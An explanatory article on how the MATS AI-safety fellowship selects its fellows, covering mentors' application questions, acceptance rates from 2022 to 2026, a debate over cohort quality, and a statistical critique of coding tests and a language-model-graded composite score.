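# How MATS selects its fellows: applications, mentor tests and acceptance rates

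## How mentors chose their own scholars, 2022 to 2025

MATS is a fellowship program for people who want to do research in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It pairs them with established researchers for about three months, mostly in Berkeley, California, and otherwise in London. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) started it with a trial in late 2021, with researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor, according to *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. MATS first stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars and later for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned online analysis of MATS applications (10 May 2026), gives the full name as Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

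MATS calls the people it admits fellows, or scholars in earlier cohorts. Mentors are the researchers who supervise fellows. People apply to a stream, which is one mentor or several who share a research agenda. A cohort is one intake, and most are numbered, such as 6.0 for Summer 2024 and 8.0 for Summer 2025. For Winter 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, free housing and food, and travel.

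Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and a mentor with a research job can do that for only a few people. The number of places therefore depends on the number of mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows. The program's own capacity also limits places. For Winter 2024-25, according to *MATS mentor selection*, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to admit 80. MATS decided which mentors to take and how many fellows each could have, but until 2025 it largely let the mentors choose their fellows.

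### A separate exam for every mentor

For Summer 2022, the first cohort with open applications, the organizers asked each mentor for a set of questions that would be enough to identify people the mentor would gladly supervise. There were six mentors at the time of the call. Each mentor judged the applicants they might supervise. Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to answer a separate set of questions for each. Applying to several took a lot of work, since an answer written for one mentor was rarely much use for another.

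The questions were more like a research exam than a job application. *My SERI MATS application*, a post by someone accepted in 2022, reproduces three sets. Alex Gray asked applicants to pick a risk that very large language models might pose in the future. They had to explain why it could matter a great deal, how to demonstrate it in a model as weak as GPT-2, how to build a benchmark for it, how to spend $10,000 on useful data, and what technique might raise the benchmark score.

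Leo Gao's questions required more background reading. They concerned "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows when its trainers cannot check every answer. Training might produce a "direct translator", which reports the system's knowledge, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human observer would believe. The two can give the same answers wherever humans can check. Gao asked why penalizing a model for resembling known human simulators fails. The applicant replied that if those simulators all behave alike on new data, the model can learn to predict them and differ in some harmless way, and that if they behave differently, the penalty may not work at all.

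Stuart Armstrong asked applicants to design an image classifier. Given two labeled sets of images (huskies and lions, say), a large unlabeled set, and classifiers C₀ to Cₙ₋₁ that already tell the two apart, they had to define a new classifier Cₙ that does the same job using different features. They then had to find a loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) that would produce such a classifier in a neural network. This was difficult because applicants had no list of features and had to decide for themselves what "different" meant. Armstrong told them there was not necessarily a canonical solution.

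The successful answers contained mistakes. The applicant wrote them in a single pass and later added notes admitting that a claim about computational hardness that had seemed established was apparently still an open question, and that another similarity measure would have suited Armstrong's problem better. Perhaps the mentors were looking for how a person thinks and forgave such errors, but one successful application is weak evidence for that.

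By October 2022 the program had 17 mentors, and some of the questions had become harder. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* described the problems used by Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares as "basically research questions". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), offered prizes of around $5,000 for excellent submissions. In one problem, applicants have a computer with unlimited speed and memory and must describe, ideally in detailed pseudocode, a scheme for producing an AI system that would actually maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. Because computing power is unlimited and this simple goal replaces the vague one of serving human values, the remaining difficulty is making a system pursue any chosen goal in the physical world. Hebbar and Soares also wanted to see failed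 ideas, with reasons for each failure, and told people not to worry about polish.

Hubinger's test was shorter, with two required answers of 250 to 1,000 words each, according to MATS's *Deceptive Alignment*, the page for his stream. For the first, applicants summarized the main arguments of "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper he co-wrote, without using any of the paper's own terminology. This is a good way to identify applicants who know the vocabulary but understand little of the argument. For the second, one option was to say which of the paper's arguments was most likely wrong. He advised applicants to try an optional challenge question only if they enjoyed that sort of thing.

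*SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*, the call for that round, warns that the questions "can be quite hard" and advises that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. Mentors' other requirements also differed widely, so a poor candidate for one stream could be a strong candidate for another. On *AI Evaluations*, a later MATS page for streams that test AI systems for dangerous abilities, one mentor listed a co-authored paper at a top machine learning conference as a key criterion. Another suggested 1,000 or more hours of Python as a rough guide, and a third stream welcomed unusual backgrounds such as knowledge of the dark web.

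Applicants who gave good answers did not always secure a full place. In Summer 2022, successful applicants were to spend four weeks reading part time and then two weeks on a research sprint with their mentor. They would move to Berkeley for the eight-week main program only if that went well. One commenter objected that this would put off cautious people, since a student who had kept the summer free could be dropped halfway through it. The commenter suggested several shorter sprints with different mentors, like laboratory rotations in PhD programs, so that a fellow would be dropped only after disappointing all of them. The objection matters more if many people are dropped at this stage. By 2023 most fellows went on from the training phase to the research phase by default, but a mentor could plan to keep fewer people than he had admitted. Neel Nanda did this, and in one 2023 round 19 people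 completed his training phase and nine continued.

### One applicant's route through Summer 2024

For Summer 2024, MATS split the application into two stages. All applicants filled in a general form, and those who passed could then choose mentors and see the mentors' selection problems. MATS warned that some mentors expected up to ten hours of work on their problems.

One applicant, whom MATS had turned down in earlier rounds, published a detailed account of this process. Of the cohort's 40 mentors, 12 invited the applicant to interview and 5 made offers. The applicant later learned that both numbers were unusually high, so the account is more useful for understanding the stages than for estimating anyone's chances.

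The general form asked for a résumé and background information and took little time. The first of three waves of mentors came some weeks later, with 18 mentors, ten of whom had questions. Some wanted answers of a few sentences and others several hundred words. They asked about research experience, conceptual problems in alignment, and what research should follow a given paper; at least one wanted a small experiment in code. A few mentors later sent more written questions or a timed coding test. The applicant had recently taken one such test, CodeSignal, for a job application at the AI company Anthropic, and reused that score.

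The applicant then had nine interviews in a single week. Most lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and one lasted 75. Mentors most often wanted ideas for a specific question they planned to study, and they pressed for detail until the ideas became concrete. They did not ask the usual behavioral questions or test mathematical formulas. The applicant had prepared by reading each mentor's papers closely, but in hindsight would have spent more of that time thinking up research. Some mentors had also moved on from their published work. Even good candidates could have a low chance of selection at this stage. According to one invitation, nine people from a pool of 200 were being interviewed for one place. Afterward, each mentor sent MATS a ranked list, and MATS made offers from the top, moving down as people declined.

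The written answers seemed to count for surprisingly little. The applicant answered selection questions for 13 mentors, and three of them offered an interview. The other nine interviews came from outside this group, and one of the five offers came from a mentor whose questions the applicant had skipped for lack of time. Interviewers were mostly interested in two items on the résumé: work on WMDP, a benchmark used in research on removing hazardous knowledge from language models, and work on testing AI systems for autonomy at METR, which evaluates such systems. The applicant concluded that research experience close to a mentor's interests mattered far more than other experience, and that lacking it had probably been the main obstacle in earlier rounds.

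The three in 13 has another possible explanation. The applicant logged 31 hours in total, but only six or seven of those went on first-round written answers for about eleven mentors, a little over half an hour each. An answer written that quickly was unlikely to stand out to a mentor who hoped for ten hours of work. And a person with two well-known projects on the résumé needs a good essay less than someone with none. *Apply to MATS 8.0*, the call for Summer 2025, names answers to mentors' questions and relevant research experience as the two main grounds for a decision. The applicant's account fits that if strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

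Selection still varied by stream in 2025. Each stream had its own application, and MATS told applicants that the steps were not standardized, so someone who had heard nothing about an interview might still be under consideration. Mentors could see what an applicant had submitted to other streams but were supposed to judge mainly on what the applicant submitted to their own. According to the unsigned analysis, streams did all the reviewing for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, and MATS added partial central review for 9.0.

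### Neel Nanda's research task

Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at the AI company Google DeepMind. Interpretability researchers study the internal workings of AI models to find out why the models behave as they do. His stream has long had its own selection process, which has no interviews and relies heavily on a single piece of work.

For the Winter 2026 cohort, with applications due on 29 August 2025, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They sent him a write-up of what they had learned and an executive summary, which they could spend up to two more hours on. General study beforehand did not count toward the limit. He also accepted existing work but held it to a higher standard, presumably because it might have taken months.

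About 32 people would enter a paid, five-week online exploration phase. For the first three weeks they prepared part time through reading, talks and small projects of a few days. For the last two they worked full time in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda then chose about eight, largely based on the sprint, for 12 weeks in Berkeley, where each pair would write a paper and meet him for an hour and a half a week. The sprint lets a mentor observe people for much longer than any interview, and shows how they work with others. It must also be harder to tell who deserves the credit, since two people produce each result.

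Ideally, an applicant taught him something by stating a hypothesis about a model, gathering evidence for and against it, and explaining both clearly. He looked for clear writing, technical skill, good taste in problems, pragmatism, and skepticism about one's own results. He was open to any topic but more excited by those close to his current interests, which had changed. He had become fairly pessimistic about reverse-engineering models completely, and preferred to study their high-level properties or put interpretability to practical use. An applicant who read only his older papers could easily have chosen a problem he no longer cared much about, although he published a long list of suggestions to prevent this. He also advised trying the obvious method before an elaborate one.

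Nanda strongly recommended that applicants use language models for coding, writing and anything else, because he wanted to know how well they would do as researchers, and researchers would have these tools. He supplied a file of background documents to load into a model. Applicants remained responsible for the quality of the result, and he would reject documents that read like careless machine output. The general MATS rule for Summer 2026 was stricter and barred applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular form or work test allowed it. Both rules are reasonable, because a short personal answer is weak evidence if a model wrote it, while a ban during a research task would test people under conditions they will never work in. But as models take over more of the execution, a write-up like the one Nanda asks for probably reveals less about technical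 skill and more about judgment.

Nanda's reason for asking so much is that he wants the most promising people, whatever their credentials. Of his eight fellows in Summer 2025, five had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability when they started. Halfway through, some of them had helped to explain "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to write faulty code starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. He also listed the backgrounds of the fellows in his four most recent cohorts, 33 people in all:

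| Background | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Machine learning PhD students or recent graduates | 9 |
| Undergraduates | 7 |
| Former software engineers | 5 |
| Independent researchers | 3 |
| Machine learning master's students | 3 |
| Quantitative traders | 2 |
| Physics PhD student | 1 |
| Machine learning postdoc | 1 |
| Neuroscience postdoc | 1 |
| Former entrepreneur | 1 |

The range of backgrounds is wide, and seven undergraduates is surprisingly many for a stream where some fellows arrive with several good papers. But this only partly supports Nanda's case. Thirteen of the 33 came from graduate study or a postdoc in machine learning, which looks good on paper, and a person new to interpretability can still have an excellent résumé. It would help to know which of the 33 a résumé reader would have rejected, and how the people Nanda turned down would have done. Fellows' success after admission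 is also partly due to his supervision. He calls the process "super noisy".

He openly acknowledges the drawbacks. The task takes a long time, and he suggests that people who find it unappealing should probably not apply. Every hundred applicants together put in about 1,200 unpaid hours. Some participants find the exploration phase very stressful, because they need one another as partners and know that most of them will not go through. Its events are optional, but most fall between 5 and 8 pm UK time, which is bad for people in Asia. People with full-time jobs may struggle to find the time. There is also little structure, with one mentor for more than 30 people, and he concedes that this works poorly for some.

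Nanda counters that the time is well spent whatever the outcome. The median participant rated the exploration phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing, though that figure leaves out everyone who failed at the first step. In the Summer 2025 round, five people who went no further with him found other MATS mentors through the phase, and he helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. Another interpretability mentor, Arthur Conmy, planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda could not take for Summer 2026. So the sprint is also, to some extent, an audition for other streams.

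The next cohort used the same format. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced a 23 December deadline, an online phase in February and March for about 32 people, and about eight in-person places from June. By 2026 Nanda had worked with about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. Neither he nor Ha said how many people attempted the research task, so the two calls only let us calculate a rate for the second step, where about one in four went through.

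## Falling acceptance rates and the dispute over quality, 2022 to 2025

MATS's overall acceptance rate fell from about one applicant in three in Summer 2022, the first open round, to about one in fifteen in Summer 2025. Ryan Kidd, then co-executive director of MATS and now its chief executive, gave both figures in November 2025 in the comments under his post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). The Summer 2025 figure, about 7%, counts only people who completed every stage of the application. Kidd also gave a rate of 4.3% for everyone who submitted the first form.

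MATS's retrospective on Summer 2023 gives 461 applicants, of whom 69 entered the training phase and 60 continued to the research phase. For the next cohort, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues counted 429 applicants and 63 scholars in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. From Summer 2024 on, the counts of completed applications come from *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of the unsigned analysis of May 2026. MATS published the numbers of places, for example in *Summer 2022* and *Summer 2025*. The only figure for cohorts 6.0 and 7.0 is a rough one of 80 to 90 scholars, from a call for applications (MATS, 2025).

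| Cohort | Applicants | Who counts as an applicant | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 (2.0) | about 94 (implied) | all applicants | 31 | 33% |
| Summer 2023 (4.0) | 461 | all applicants | 69 in training, 60 in research | 15%, 13% |
| Winter 2023-24 (5.0) | 429 | all applicants | 63 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 1,184 | completed applications | 80 to 90 | 7% to 8% |
| Winter 2024-25 (7.0) | 878 | completed applications | 80 to 90 | 9% to 10% |
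| Summer 2025 (8.0) | about 2,300 (implied) | first forms | 98 | 4.3% |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 1,454 | completed applications | 98 | 6.7% |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 1,296 | completed applications | at least 117 offers | at least 9% |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 2,210 | "completed", but probably first forms | 120 | 5.4% |

The figure of 94 applicants for Summer 2022 comes from dividing 31 places by Kidd's 33%, and the figure of 2,300 first forms comes from dividing 98 places by 4.3%. Dividing the same 98 places by 1,454 completed applications gives 6.7%, which rounds to Kidd's 7%, so the unsigned analysis seems to use the same records he did. For Winter 2026, it includes only offers to people who had taken a coding test, so the true offer rate may be above 9%. Offers also outnumber places, because some people decline.

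In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kidd suggested that applicants focus on the 7%. The 7% is also the better figure to compare with 2022 and 2023, when everyone had to answer a mentor's questions to apply. By that measure, the rate fell to a fifth of its 2022 level, whereas using the 4.3% would give an eighth. Most of the fall came by Summer 2024. The rate has fluctuated since then, partly because fewer people apply to the winter rounds.

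### What counts as a completed application

MATS received 2,210 applications for Summer 2026, 70% more than six months earlier, but much of the increase probably comes from a change in the application. For Winter 2026, MATS considered only people who had completed a general form and applied to at least one stream. For Summer 2026, it shortened the general form to one or two hours' work and asked for more only from people who advanced. Only about 600 applicants later got to apply to streams, but all 2,210 count as completed applications.

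A fairer comparison is with the roughly 2,300 first forms of Summer 2025. By that measure, the number of applicants did not grow in a year, and the acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to 5.4%. This is surprising, since a shorter form should attract more people. The 2,300 is an estimate and may include incomplete forms. Still, the claim in the unsigned analysis that the pool has roughly doubled since 7.0 rests on comparing a small winter round under the old rules with a summer round under the new ones.

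Acceptance rates also varied widely between mentors, from 0% to 31% in Summer 2023 and from 2.6% to 33% in Winter 2023-24. The mentor who accepted no one had received no application that met the required standard. MATS wrote that it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because mentors have little time and a few exceptional people probably account for most of the program's impact.

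### Mentors face selection too

Kidd reported that MATS accepted every prospective mentor in Summer 2022 but only 27% for Winter 2026. Most of the drop came after Summer 2023, when MATS had 15 mentors and turned away only about two people who had expressed interest. By Summer 2025, there were 115 prospective mentors for 57 places. On Jacob Haimes's podcast *Into AI Safety*, Kidd said that 275 people had applied to be mentors for Summer 2026 and that MATS had to reject about 80%. That would leave about 55 mentors, but MATS lists 100 for that cohort, so the figures conflict unless the list includes colleagues who joined through a team.

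About 30 outside advisers reviewed those 275 applications. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% outright and rejected the bottom 40%. For the rest, it considered how earlier fellows had rated returning mentors and whether new mentors would broaden the range of research. Kidd calls this a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks the advisers, the advisers help pick the mentors, and the mentors pick the fellows.

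MATS has grown mostly by adding mentors. Seven mentors supervised 31 fellows in 2022, and 57 supervised 98 in 2025. So most of the people judging applicants in 2025 had not done so in 2022, which makes it hard to say whether fellows have become better or worse.

### The argument of November 2025

In his post, Kidd called for the field to grow much faster. He did not see why this should lower its quality, since programs such as MATS could keep their standards high however many weak candidates applied. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, replied that they could not. He argued that rejected applicants still believe they deserve a place, and that they work out what selectors look for and imitate it, which makes almost every way of judging talent less reliable. In his view, stricter standards do not solve this if the people who meet them are increasingly those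 who are good at imitation.

Kidd answered that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Habryka found this astonishing and thought the median participant had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts. He wrote that by the end of a program, half of the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He conceded that they might be better machine learning researchers than the early scholars, but thought they contributed less to the field.

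Kidd then cited the acceptance rates. He added that measures of technical ability had consistently risen, naming mentors' ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores, though he had no charts ready. Habryka replied that a falling acceptance rate was the premise of his argument, since the rate goes down when more people try to game a selection process.

He was right that the rate does not support Kidd's view, but it does not support Habryka's either. Suppose 500 people apply, 100 of them are good, and MATS admits 70 of the good ones. If another 1,000 unsuitable people apply and MATS still admits 70, the rate drops from 14% to under 5%, whether mentors pick the same 70 people or admit a worse group because they can no longer recognize the good applicants. When another commenter made a similar point, Kidd said that he had not meant the rate as counter-evidence on its own.

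Habryka was more interested in the mentors' ratings. He suspected that they had risen because MATS had taken on more mentors who wanted little besides machine learning skill, and he asked whether Kidd had the ratings broken down by mentor. Kidd thought this explanation was basically right. More and more mentors cared mainly about research execution, and he thought this was good because people could learn strategy on the job. So a large part of the dispute was about what MATS should select for. Kidd also expected some shift back toward strategic knowledge as AI takes over more of the execution.

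A fellow who had attended both Summer 2023 and Summer 2025 guessed that quality had gone down slightly. Some members of the 2025 cohort seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, although most were very concerned about it. The fellow also met fewer very impressive people in the later cohort, but fewer very incompetent ones too. If this impression is accurate, average quality could have stayed the same while the best people became rarer, which would hurt a program that expects most of its impact to come from them. A mentor in the discussion complained that most projects at a recent poster session looked shallow. He partly blamed incentives, since a finished project helps a fellow's career more than three months of thinking.

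One commenter accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors and that he had relied on a committee that included experts in their field. The commenter later called this criticism low-effort and described MATS as the most impressively well-run organization they had encountered, but still held MATS responsible for deferring to the committee.

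According to MATS, mentors in Winter 2023-24 rated the median scholar 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk, and gave 85% of scholars at least a 6. A 5 meant that a scholar cared but might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient. That cohort was unusually heavy on experimental research, so the ratings count against the idea that technically minded cohorts are indifferent. But they came three cohorts before Summer 2025, and a person can be committed without being able to explain the arguments.

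### What the mentors' ratings show

The unsigned analysis appeared six months after this exchange and includes data on several of the claims. It consists of 31 short reports on applicants to cohorts 6.0 to 10.0, written to help design selection for the autumn 2026 cohort. The author evidently had access to detailed internal records. A note about a faulty form ends with "Saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI assistant did at least some of the work.

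The tables are more trustworthy than the commentary. In one report the author writes that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but the report's own table shows it falling from 44% to 35%. Sample sizes for the same calculation differ from page to page. The author also made no overall correction for the number of comparisons, so some findings are probably due to chance, and results that recur in several cohorts deserve more confidence than those that appear once.

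*Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, the summary of the reports that compare cohorts, puts mentors' average rating of their fellows between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in every cohort from 6.0 to 9.0. In each cohort, between 25% and 35% of fellows got 8 or more. Another page in the same analysis gives averages of 6.98 to 7.10, but those are just as flat. Neither set of averages shows the steady rise Kidd described or the steady decline Habryka described.

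However, flat ratings are weak evidence that quality was constant. Mentors changed between cohorts, and they may judge fellows against what they have come to expect, so a better cohort could get the same ratings. The ratings also start in mid-2024, so they leave out the early scholars Habryka admired. A better test, which he suggested, would be to compare ratings of the same mentors' fellows over several years.

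The ratings are even less useful for assessing his claim about existential risk. Mentors scored fellows separately on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that the four scores mostly move together, with a single factor accounting for 60% to 80% of the variation. This looks like a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. A mentor who is pleased with a fellow's experiments may give high marks for safety knowledge without testing it. The fellow who had attended both cohorts proposed a more direct check, a short test without internet access on questions such as why a trained AI system might seek power.

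### The coding test

MATS first used CodeSignal, a test of general programming ability, for Winter 2023-24, at the suggestion of mentor Ethan Perez. The budget covered tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take one. Rocket and colleagues found that 40% of accepted scholars had a perfect score of 600, compared with 15% of applicants. One mentor turned down an applicant with a perfect score and later wished the applicants had had more programming experience.

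Kidd cited rising CodeSignal scores as a sign of rising ability. But if mentors choose fellows partly by their scores, fellows' scores will tend to rise whether or not the research improves. Checking whether fellows with higher scores go on to do better work would be more informative.

*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with both admission and mentors' later ratings of fellows. For admission, it uses AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. A useless test would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one would have an AUC of 1. For the ratings, it uses a rank correlation, which would be +1 if scores and ratings put fellows in exactly the same order, −1 if the orders were opposite, and about 0 if they were unrelated.

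| Cohort | Applicants with a score | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The scores predicted admission fairly well but did not predict which fellows their mentors would rate highly. The link with admission is unsurprising, because reviewers could see the scores. Counting cheating as a score of zero probably also made the test look slightly better at predicting admission than it was. The groups were so small that each result for mentor ratings has a margin of error of about 0.25 either way. A modest positive relationship is therefore possible in any one cohort, but three results near or below zero make a strong one unlikely.

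The author concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight. That may be right, but the data cover only people who were good enough to get in, which can hide a real relationship. Suppose coding and judgment each account for half of a fellow's performance, and mentors admit anyone whose two marks add up to at least 14. Three people who just qualify might have 10 for coding and 4 for judgment, 7 and 7, and 4 and 10. All three perform equally well, so the coding mark predicts nothing among them, even though coding is half of performance. The better coders in this group also have worse judgment, because a weak coder needed excellent judgment to get in.

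The same effect could explain another result that might seem to favor Habryka. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Good programmers may care less about AI risk, or mentors may have accepted weaker programmers only when they were unusually committed. Data on admitted fellows cannot separate these explanations. The results do support the view that a few more points on CodeSignal are a poor reason to prefer one person over another when both are already strong enough to be admitted, but they do not show that MATS could safely admit people who cannot code.

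### How much an application can predict

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* extends the question to the rest of the application. The author combined CodeSignal scores, education and a count of relevant experience into a formula for predicting mentors' ratings. For MATS 8.0 and 9.0, the formula also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. It accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings (R²) for 7.0, 34% for 8.0 and 26% for 9.0. The author summarizes this as less than 25%, although two of the three values are higher.

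Even so, these figures probably overstate the application's predictive power, because a formula with several inputs always fits a small group partly by luck. The author's description suggests five inputs for 7.0 and nine for the later cohorts, with 55 to 67 fellows in each. Random numbers would give an average R² of about 0.09 for 7.0, and 0.14 and 0.17 for the later cohorts. The actual result for 7.0 is no better than that, and the other two are only moderately better.

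Much of a fellow's rating depends on what happens after admission, including the choice of project and how well the fellow and mentor get along. The author thinks that an application can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork. The data fit the claim about the top fifth well, but the claim about identifying unlikely candidates is harder to check because mentors never rated the applicants MATS rejected.

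## Central scoring of applications in 2026

For Summer 2026, MATS added a central review of applications before mentors made their choices. A language model screened every application and graded those that passed against written rubrics. Mentors then chose mostly from the applicants who had scored well.

The process had three stages, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of the unsigned analysis of May 2026. In the first stage, applicants filled in a form describing their background, experience and motivation. They picked one or more tracks, the broad research areas into which MATS groups its streams: Empirical (experiments on AI systems), Theory, Policy & Strategy, Technical Governance, and Compute Infrastructure. The language model then rejected applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second stage, it graded the remaining applicants' materials,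 and those who did well enough could apply to streams. In the third stage, each stream reviewed its own applicants and ranked the ones it would accept.

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview, or ranked | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
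| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS received 2,210 applications, including seven duplicates, which leaves a total of 2,203. The 63 people whom streams ranked but who did not get an offer from MATS went on a waiting list. The figure of about 600 people reaching mentors, used throughout the analysis, seems to cover only the Empirical track.

Mentors still made the final admissions decisions, but they now accounted for less than half of the rejections. The two central stages eliminated 1,399 applicants, and mentors rejected 615.

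| Track | Applied | Reached mentors | Ranked | Offers | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy & Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |

Empirical had the highest offer rate, although the author's commentary suggests that smaller tracks did better at most stages. Policy & Strategy applicants were more likely than Empirical ones to reach mentors (45% against 38%), but mentors then ranked fewer of them. The tracks overlap, so these rates are not the odds of getting a place in each track. The offers in the table add up to 180, but only 126 people got one. An applicant who chose both Theory and Empirical and got a place in an Empirical stream also counts among Theory's 36 offers.

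### The composite score

For the Empirical track, MATS combined the language model's grades into a single composite score, which runs from 0 to 4:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Before putting the research grade into the formula, MATS multiplies it by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they want, by 0.85 if it is adjacent, and by 0.60 if it is distant.

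A hypothetical applicant scores 3 for research, 3 for machine learning engineering, 2 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 2 for soft skills. Their technical execution score is 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.9, which adds 1.015 to the total, and soft skills add 0.3. Research adds 1.5 if the experience is directly relevant, 1.275 if adjacent and 0.9 if distant, so the total is 2.815, 2.59 or 2.215 respectively.

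The difference is large enough to put the same person comfortably above or clearly below 2.46, the average score of Empirical applicants who went on to apply to streams. To make up for distant experience, this applicant would need full marks on all three technical grades and about 3.4 for soft skills. The timing is also a problem, because applications were scored before people applied to streams. MATS presumably relied on the streams they had marked on the first form, but marking any was optional for most tracks.

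MATS chose the weights by judgment. *Are the composite weights right?* calculated which weights would best have predicted whom mentors ranked, using 480 applicants who had all five grades. Research skills got 57% of the total weight, mathematics 23%, software engineering 15%, soft skills 5% and machine learning engineering nothing. The zero for machine learning engineering is odd for a program in which most people do machine learning research, but it doesn't necessarily mean that mentors ignored this skill. People who are good at machine learning engineering tend to be good at software engineering too, and a statistical model can't easily separate the effects of the two skills.

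The exact weights hardly matter. The formula MATS used had an AUC of 0.67 in this group, where 0.5 is chance, and weighting all five grades equally did just as well. The fitted weights reached 0.71, but the author seems to have tested them on the same people used to fit them, which would inflate the result.

### How well the score matched mentors' choices

*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the score predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.82 among everyone who picked the Empirical track and 0.68 among those who reached mentors. The author rightly calls the lower figure the more honest test, because applicants whose scores kept them from reaching mentors had almost no chance of being ranked, however good they were.

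The inflation can be very large. Of the 1,683 Empirical applicants, 892 never applied to a stream and 791 did. (This is more than the 638 in the stage counts, and the author does not explain why.) Suppose that all 892 had lower scores than all 791, and that mentors then picked their 147 applicants at random from the 791. The score would be useless for telling good applicants from bad among the 791, yet the AUC for the whole pool would still be 0.79. So the 0.82 mostly measures how strictly MATS applied its own cutoff.

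Even the AUC of 0.68 may be too high. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 Empirical applicants who reached mentors into tenths by score. From the lowest tenth to the highest, mentors ranked 19%, 7%, 30%, 2%, 28%, 16%, 26%, 28%, 35% and 38%. These rates give an AUC of only about 0.62. The 0.68 was calculated with another 216 people included, whom mentors ranked much less often. Some of them probably got through on a different track and had very low Empirical scores, which would make the formula look better than it was.

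In the same table, mentors ranked about 32 people from the lowest three tenths of this group, a quarter of everyone they ranked in it, and all of them got an offer or a place on the waiting list. This contradicts the author's conclusion that applicants in the lowest tenths "essentially never get ranked". The author recommends rejecting everyone in this group below the 30th or 40th percentile, which would save MATS some reviewing time but lose people its mentors wanted.

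A fairer way to judge the score is to look at applicants who reached mentors despite missing the cutoff. MATS let some through using the language model's recommendations about which applicants suited which streams. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* counts 118 of them, excluding one stream with its own selection process. Mentors ranked 11% of them, compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants who applied to streams. This suggests that they were weaker on average, as their scores indicated, but using the score alone would have excluded 13 applicants mentors wanted. Nobody knows how many such applicants were among the 892. The rate for other low scorers is probably lower, since the 118 were selected because the model's output marked them as promising.

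The model recommended too many applicants for its advice to be much use beyond a first screen. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams ranked only about 3% of the applicants the model recommended to them. Streams almost never ranked applicants it advised against, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because each stream ranks so few applicants that advising against everyone would nearly always be right.

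All these tests measure agreement with mentors, who can be wrong. The Summer 2026 fellows had not started when the author wrote, so there were no ratings of their work. The closest substitute was a five-hour research engineering task, unrelated to MATS's rubric, that the "megastream", a large joint stream with mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and elsewhere, gave to some of its applicants. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between composite scores and task results among the 87 people who completed it. Of the five grades, software engineering had the highest correlation, at 0.15, and mathematics had a slightly negative one. With 87 people, the true correlation for the composite could be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.26. Everyone who took the task had already passed several cuts, which can hide a real relationship, as with CodeSignal. Also,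 half of the composite is research skill, and a timed engineering task may not need much of it.

### The research-taste test

Some Empirical streams also asked applicants to take a test of research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Applicants read a scenario about nanobots and evaluated a proposed research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 people who took the test.

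| Result | Applicants | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |

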